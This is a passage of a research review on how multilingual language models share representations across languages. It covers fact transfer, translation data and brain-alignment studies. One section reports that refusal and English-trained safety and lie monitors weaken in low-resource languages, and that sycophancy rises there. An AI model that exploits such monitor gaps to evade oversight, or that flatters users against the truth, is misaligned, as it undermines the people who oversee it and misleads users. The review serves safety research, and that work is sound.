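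This is strong evidence that these models do not store most facts separately for each language. It is weaker evidence about their hidden states, because several of the models can write out their reasoning and could have translated the question first. One possible explanation for the lower certainty is a weaker link from Hebrew to the stored fact.

Experiments that control the training text have found much less sharing. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed particular facts from a model's Persian training text, so it could only have learned them from English. After they also removed clues that made guessing easy, only a small fraction of the facts carried over, mostly those about people and things that appeared often in the English text. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports that models in a controlled setting developed separate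 representations of the same fact very early in training. Models with more unified representations were better at answering questions about facts they had learned in the other language.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that sharing depends on the model and the fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that as models have improved, inconsistency between languages has moved to new tasks rather than disappeared, and that it is more common for rarer facts. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) still found noticeable differences between languages in several models with more than 20 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't remove the inconsistency.

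### Refusing harmful requests

Researchers look for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests as a direction in its hidden states, which they calculate by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) examined whether languages share this direction. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, summarises the 2025 paper as finding nearly parallel directions across languages, but points out that only one of the 14 languages it covered, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource.

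Ivanova also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Only the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. Harmful and harmless requests were also much less distinct in the low-resource languages. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means complete separation, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Yoruba 0.09, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. Adding the English direction to the hidden states raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all three languages, to 99% in Belarusian but only 59% in Bashkir and 57% in Tajik.

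Models generally refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They argue that the models often represent the harm internally but don't refuse. A direction calculated from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, most of which scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

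Harmful requests scored lower along this direction in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. An English threshold fails on Urdu in much the same way in Datta and colleagues' example. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then strengthened the direction for requests above it and removed it for those below. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests reached 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. The models still answered some harmful requests even with the direction strengthened, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

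Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that obviously harmless requests make the test too easy. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but resembles a violent one. They trained a classifier on English and tested it on both obvious cases and lookalikes:

| Language | Obvious cases | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
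| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and Aya Expanse 8B gave similar ones. A program had translated all the requests, so bad translations could have caused the drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well, but the drop was about ten times larger in Telugu than in Vietnamese.

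This check is weaker than it looks because it measures how many characters match. Whether a lookalike is harmful can depend on a single word, and mistranslating that word could barely affect the score. The two tests also used different harmful requests. Still, the results suggest that English-trained monitors detect a coarse signal in low-resource languages, enough for obvious cases but not borderline ones.

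Training monitors on more languages doesn't reliably help. Datta and colleagues' detectors of wrong answers did much better in Urdu when trained on five languages instead of only English. But in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), retraining a detector of harmful requests on ten languages lowered its average score by 0.006. The score rose in one family of models and fell in three.

### Honesty and flattery

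A monitor for lies seems to carry over better, at least between widely used languages. *Rift* (2026) reports that a classifier trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when prompt lengths matched. All four languages have plenty of training text, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would work in languages like Amharic. The classifier may also partly detect how the researchers got the model to lie. When classifiers were transferred between different ways of eliciting lies, the average score within a model family was 0.87.

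Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, follows the same pattern as refusal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), which covers six models and 38 languages, reports that sycophancy rises sharply in low-resource languages. Training against it in English can reduce it in another language, though it may remain common. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training reduced the rate of sycophantic answers in Chinese from 97.5% to 75.2%.

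### Training text, script or distance

Languages with little training text often also differ from English in script and family, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps come from the lack of text, the script or the family. The cause seems to depend on what has to transfer between languages.

How well models transfer facts between languages depends heavily on script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) compared several predictors of whether a model answers correctly in a language other than the fact's original one. Sharing a script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 points on one test and 13.3 on another. When the two languages shared a script, the main limit was how well the model handled the language of the question.

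Names probably explain much of this. "Einstein" looks the same in English and German, but a model has to learn separately that the Persian spelling refers to the same person. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models hardly ever recall a fact consistently when they fail to match its subject across languages.

The amount of training text in a language explains the gaps in recognising harm better than its script does. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but only Belarusian behaved like English. Swahili uses the same alphabet as English, but Balani and Panda's classifier did worse in it than in Hindi or Chinese. They found that a language's resource level still predicted the drop after controlling for translation quality, with a correlation of about 0.7.

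Part of this effect may come from the tokenizer. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and about one in Chinese. When Balani and Panda also controlled for this, the correlation fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically reliable. But Hindi had a much smaller drop than Amharic, even though it takes about as many tokens. Nine languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

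Linguistic distance has some effect of its own. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) used databases of grammar and other language properties to predict how much training in one language helps another. The predictions still worked for scripts and language families that the researchers had left out when fitting their model. But when both languages in a pair were new, the correlation with the true values was only about 0.41.

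*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) directly compares explanations based on training data and on linguistic distance, though only in translation models. It uses each to predict how similar two languages' representations are when the model translates them into English. The average error was 0.021 using properties of the training data, 0.034 using linguistic distances, and 0.016 using both.

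More training text doesn't always make a language a better source, though. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested how well models apply examples in one language to a task in another. Examples in low-resource languages worked better on average than examples in high-resource ones, and non-Latin scripts worked better than Latin ones.

Serbian could help separate script from the other explanations, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Researchers could train models on equal amounts of Serbian in each script and compare how many facts carry over from English. Grammar, vocabulary and the amount of text could not explain any difference, but researchers would also have to make sure the tokenizer handled both scripts equally well.

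## Where the comparison with translation systems and bilinguals breaks down

The history of machine translation and the research on bilinguals together suggest an argument about language models:

1. Translation systems, bilingual people and multilingual language models face the same problem, which is to express the same meanings in different languages.
2. Translation systems and bilinguals solve it with one representation of meaning for all their languages.
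3. Systems that face the same problem arrive at the same kind of solution.
4. Language models therefore have one representation of meaning for all their languages.
5. A representation that all of a system's languages share is universal.
6. Language models therefore have universal representations.

Patching experiments directly support a version of step 4, so that version doesn't need the analogy. But the analogy is also supposed to explain why models share meanings and how far the sharing will go, and that explanation depends on the premises.

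### Whether the problem is the same

Premise 1 is only roughly true. Engineers built translation systems to translate, whereas a language model learns to predict how a text continues, and nearly every text it trains on is in a single language. It could in principle become good at French and at Chinese without connecting them.

Bilinguals also learn differently from language models. A child who hears "dog" and "perro" while stroking the same animal can connect the words through the animal, whereas a model trained only on text can only connect them through how people use them. Most bilinguals know only a few languages, and many learn the second after the first. The Revised Hierarchical Model depends on this order, but most language models don't learn their languages one after another. Swallow, which was trained mostly on English and then mostly on Japanese, is closer to a human learner in this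 respect.

### Translations that nobody meant to include

Models also learn from large numbers of translated sentences, even when developers don't add any on purpose. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for passages that combined English with any of 44 other languages. Only 0.34% of passages contained a sentence and its translation, but these gave more than 30 million pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. The pairs were of good quality: a French–English translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on about as many pairs from a standard collection.

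Briakou and colleagues then trained two smaller models on different selections of this text. The table shows their average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages in two languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
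| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without translations, the small model lost more than half its score and the larger one less than a tenth. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so larger models seem to depend less on translations. The score of 17.3 for English-only training is surprisingly high, though the filter probably missed some text in other languages.

Languages with more ordinary text tended to have more passages with translations (a correlation of 0.94). So when a model does badly in a low-resource language, the shortage of translations could be part of the reason.

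Later experiments suggest that translated text in the training data matters much more for a model's ability to translate than for whether its languages share representations. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models on English and Finnish, with translated pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. They compared the hidden states of translated sentences using a similarity measure that ignores rotation and stretching between the two languages' spaces. The similarity peaked at about 0.7 in all four models. The translated pairs may have sped up sharing early in training, but they made little difference by the end.

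However, 5% of each model's training text came from the collection of translations, so the model without pairs was presumably trained on many of the same sentences separately. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether it helps to put a sentence next to its translation, but a weaker test of whether it helps to have the same content in both languages.

Without mixed-language documents, Shao and colleagues' models lost more than half their BLEU score for translation, but their accuracy at answering questions across languages changed little. It fell from 30.4% to 27.5% when the passage was in one language and the question and answer in another, and rose from 21.7% to 23.2% when only the question was in a different language. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Southeast Asian languages. Replacing translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered scores for translation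 into English from 38.0 to 23.2, but had no significant effect on two of three other tests. According to *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, joining documents to their translations did not consistently improve general understanding unless a second stage of training followed.

### Translating without a common medium

Premise 2 is wrong about many translation systems. METEO and Systran were useful for years without a common medium, so a model's success at translation doesn't prove that it has one. The additive pattern that Brinton and colleagues found in translation scores is better evidence of a common medium than high scores would be.

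The premise is closer to the truth for bilinguals, but the recordings by Chen and by Yan and colleagues suggest that something changes between languages even when most of the meaning is shared.

Even the translation systems that used an interlingua are a poor guide to what a language model contains. Richens chose the elements of his interlingua himself, so he knew what each one meant, and two sentences either had the same representation or they didn't. In a language model, training produces the shared space, the sharing is a matter of degree, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what a direction in that space represents. They can't assume that the space leaves out everything specific to a language, because nobody designed it to.

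An interlingua system also produced the target text from the interlingua alone, whereas a language model can use attention to take some details directly from the source words.

### From labour to capacity

The main argument for using an interlingua was that engineers would have fewer modules to write. Nobody writes a language model's modules, so this argument can't explain why a model would share representations across languages.

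The nearest counterpart is limited capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and storing each fact once leaves more room for everything else. Suppose that knowledge of the world takes up 10 units of capacity, and the words and grammar of each language take up 1. These figures are invented, but they show how the saving grows:

| | Separate knowledge for each language | Shared knowledge |
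|---|---|---|
| 2 languages | 22 units | 12 units |
| 20 languages | 220 units | 30 units |

If this is right, a model with many languages is under more pressure to share representations than a bilingual person is. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that limited capacity may be why their models shared representations without translated pairs, but they did not test this. Languages did seem to compete for parameters in Janeiro and colleagues' encoder.

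But capacity can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a larger model should share less across languages, because it has room for separate copies, yet Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Capacity also can't explain why models each trained on a single language develop similar geometries, since they have no parameters in common. It could still explain why languages within one model use the same coordinates rather than rotated copies of the same geometry.

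### Circular measurements

Brain studies report that speakers of different languages represent meaning alike, but many of them measure meaning with multilingual models. Those models already place translations close together, so these studies are weaker evidence that shared representations are universal.

de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, used 20 multilingual models to predict brain activity in people listening to their native languages. In the first part of the study, they fitted weights that linked a model's hidden states to brain activity in eleven languages. They then applied these weights to the hidden states for a twelfth language and compared the predictions with its speakers' brain activity. The predictions were better than chance, even across language families. The method also worked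 on nine further languages, including when the original brain data came from people reading English.

Suppose a model gives English "wall" and German "Wand" the same vector. Weights fitted to English must then predict the same activity for both words, so any distinctive response to "Wand" among German speakers would count only as error. The predictions could still have failed, so their success is evidence that the speakers have something in common. But the method is biased towards finding what the model already represents alike across languages, so it can't independently show that the model's shared space is universal. As one would expect, the predictions carried over best with models that placed translations closest together.

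Word length and frequency did not explain the results, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. These controls make shared meaning a more likely explanation, but they don't remove the circularity. The title of a later version, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, is a more limited claim. Chen's study of Chinese–English bilinguals also used word vectors aligned across languages, but it fitted separate weights for each language, so it could detect differences.

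*Open reviews* (2025), on the website of Samuel Nastase, a co-author of Zada's study, calls the results of de Varda and colleagues compelling overall but raises other concerns. The researchers used an English task to select the brain areas to study, which may have favoured areas that respond to several languages. They also averaged activity over the whole language network and left out participants whose responses didn't match those of others who spoke the same language. All the participants also knew English, so the study can't show what people who speak only one language have in common.

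### When the models have one language each

Zada and colleagues avoided this circularity by using a separate model for each language. They used brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. For each English listener, they fitted weights that predicted brain activity from the English model's hidden states. They then used these weights to predict activity for a part of the story left out of the fitting, and compared the predictions with the average activity of the Chinese and French listeners for the same sentences. This calculation used no Chinese or French vectors, so a multilingual model could not have created the match.

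The predictions worked across languages in nearly the same brain areas as within a language, though slightly less well. This is good evidence that the listeners' brains shared something, but what they shared may not be only meaning. For example, long sentences tend to have long translations, and listeners' attention may rise at the same points in the story whatever the language.

Zada and colleagues also compared the models with each other. They used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best matched one model's sentence vectors to another's, then tested it on the rest. The similarity was clear but modest. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers.

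Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found a stronger match between models that were each trained on text in one of nine languages. Their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations were no longer paired. The score was higher for related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). English text that slipped into the other languages' training data is unlikely to explain the match, because it made up at most 0.1% of that data.

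They then tested whether one model could use another's hidden states. For instance, they could rotate the English model's state at "France" and insert it into the German model in place of the state for a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model became more likely to answer with the inserted country's capital. The figure was 98% when the inserted state came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random states. The rotation also worked in most cases for French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, and the lowest figure for any language was 66%.

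This is impressive for models that were trained separately. But the test is easier than it sounds, because a capital can become more likely without becoming the model's answer. The researchers also needed translated sentences to find the rotation, although the models had developed matching geometries without them.

If models trained on only one language develop similar geometries, a multilingual model's shared space may result less from its multilingual training than the analogy with bilinguals suggests.

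### Which brains a model resembles

If a model's representations were universal, they should predict every listener's brain activity about equally well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, tested this on the same recordings of *The Little Prince*. They gave each model the story in the listener's language. A score of 1 in the table is the best that the noise in the scans allows:

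| Model | Main training language | English listeners | French listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Llama-2 and Baichuan2 have the same size and design, so the difference probably comes from their training text. This counts against the idea that any good language model arrives at the same representation of meaning. It is weaker evidence against a shared space inside each model, because Llama-2 may process Chinese too poorly to map it to the right concepts. Each language group was also scanned at a different site, though Guo and colleagues partly corrected for this by adjusting for noise.

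Zada and colleagues found a gradient within a single multilingual model too. Using translations of the story into dozens of languages, they predicted brain activity better the more similar the translation's language was to the listener's own. Since the translations came from the English version, this may partly reflect a bias towards languages similar to English.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

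The boldest version of the universal claim goes beyond language. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from text, images or other data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

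Their main evidence came from comparing neighbours. Given a set of pictures with captions, a researcher finds the k pictures that an image model places closest to a given picture, and the k captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is

agreement = number of items in both groups / k

averaged over all the items. With k = 10, if three of a picture's neighbours match those of its caption, the score for that item is 0.3. By chance, the expected score is about k/n, where n is the number of items.

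Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the original set of 1,024 items was too small. If it contains only a few cars, those will be another car's nearest neighbours in both models, because nothing in the set is closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in the image model, but captions about the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million items, agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but models with the same representation should agree at every level of detail. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew along with the set, so the models do share broad categories.

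If images and text produce different fine distinctions, a model that has only read about dogs may represent them differently from a bilingual person who has seen them, even if both use one representation for "dog" and "perro".

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can appear more similar by chance. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

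Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items many times, repeating the whole search for the best match each time, and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The trend towards greater similarity in overall geometry then largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in different models, but their distances from those neighbours did not match. The researchers therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and name this view after Aristotle.

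Both conclusions are disputed. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand items reflect broad categories, so the agreement that survives is not really local. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the overall trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the search for the best layer, so it is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

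These disputes mostly concern images and text, and two languages probably have more in common than a picture and its caption. But similar problems could affect comparisons between languages. Using a rotation, Zhou and colleagues found the right translation 89% of the time among the test sentences, and 78% when they added the other sentences, making the set about five times larger. A test with millions of sentences would show whether representations of different languages also match only at the level of broad categories.

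High similarity can also have causes unrelated to meaning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.86 between untrained models and 0.61 between trained ones, so some similarity comes from the design of the networks. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences, which removes much of this effect but perhaps not all. Leino and Tiedemann found that even an untrained model gave translations more similar states than it gave random pairs of sentences, possibly because translations share names. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with capitals is therefore better evidence than their similarity scores.

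### A common subject

Even perfect agreement between models' representations would not show that they are the one correct way to represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring correctness from agreement because a state that correlates with something doesn't necessarily represent it. A state that is active for dogs might represent dogs, pets or things that people take for walks, and finding the same state in two models wouldn't show which.

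A simpler explanation for the agreement is that people write about the same things. Speakers of English, Chinese and French all have parents, eat meals and talk about the weather, so texts in the three languages describe similar relations between similar things. Zada and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They also say that their findings aren't evidence for universal properties of language, and that a professionally translated children's book probably understates the differences.

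If this explanation is right, premise 5 is wrong. A representation can be common to every language in a model because the speakers of those languages have similar lives, and still leave out distinctions that matter in a community whose texts the model wasn't trained on.

Researchers could test this by training an English and a Chinese model on separate texts about the same subjects, such as cooking and medicine, and a second English model on different subjects, such as law and astronomy. They would then compare the models on everyday sentences. If the first English model resembled the Chinese one more than it resembled the other English one, subject matter would explain the convergence better than anything universal about language.
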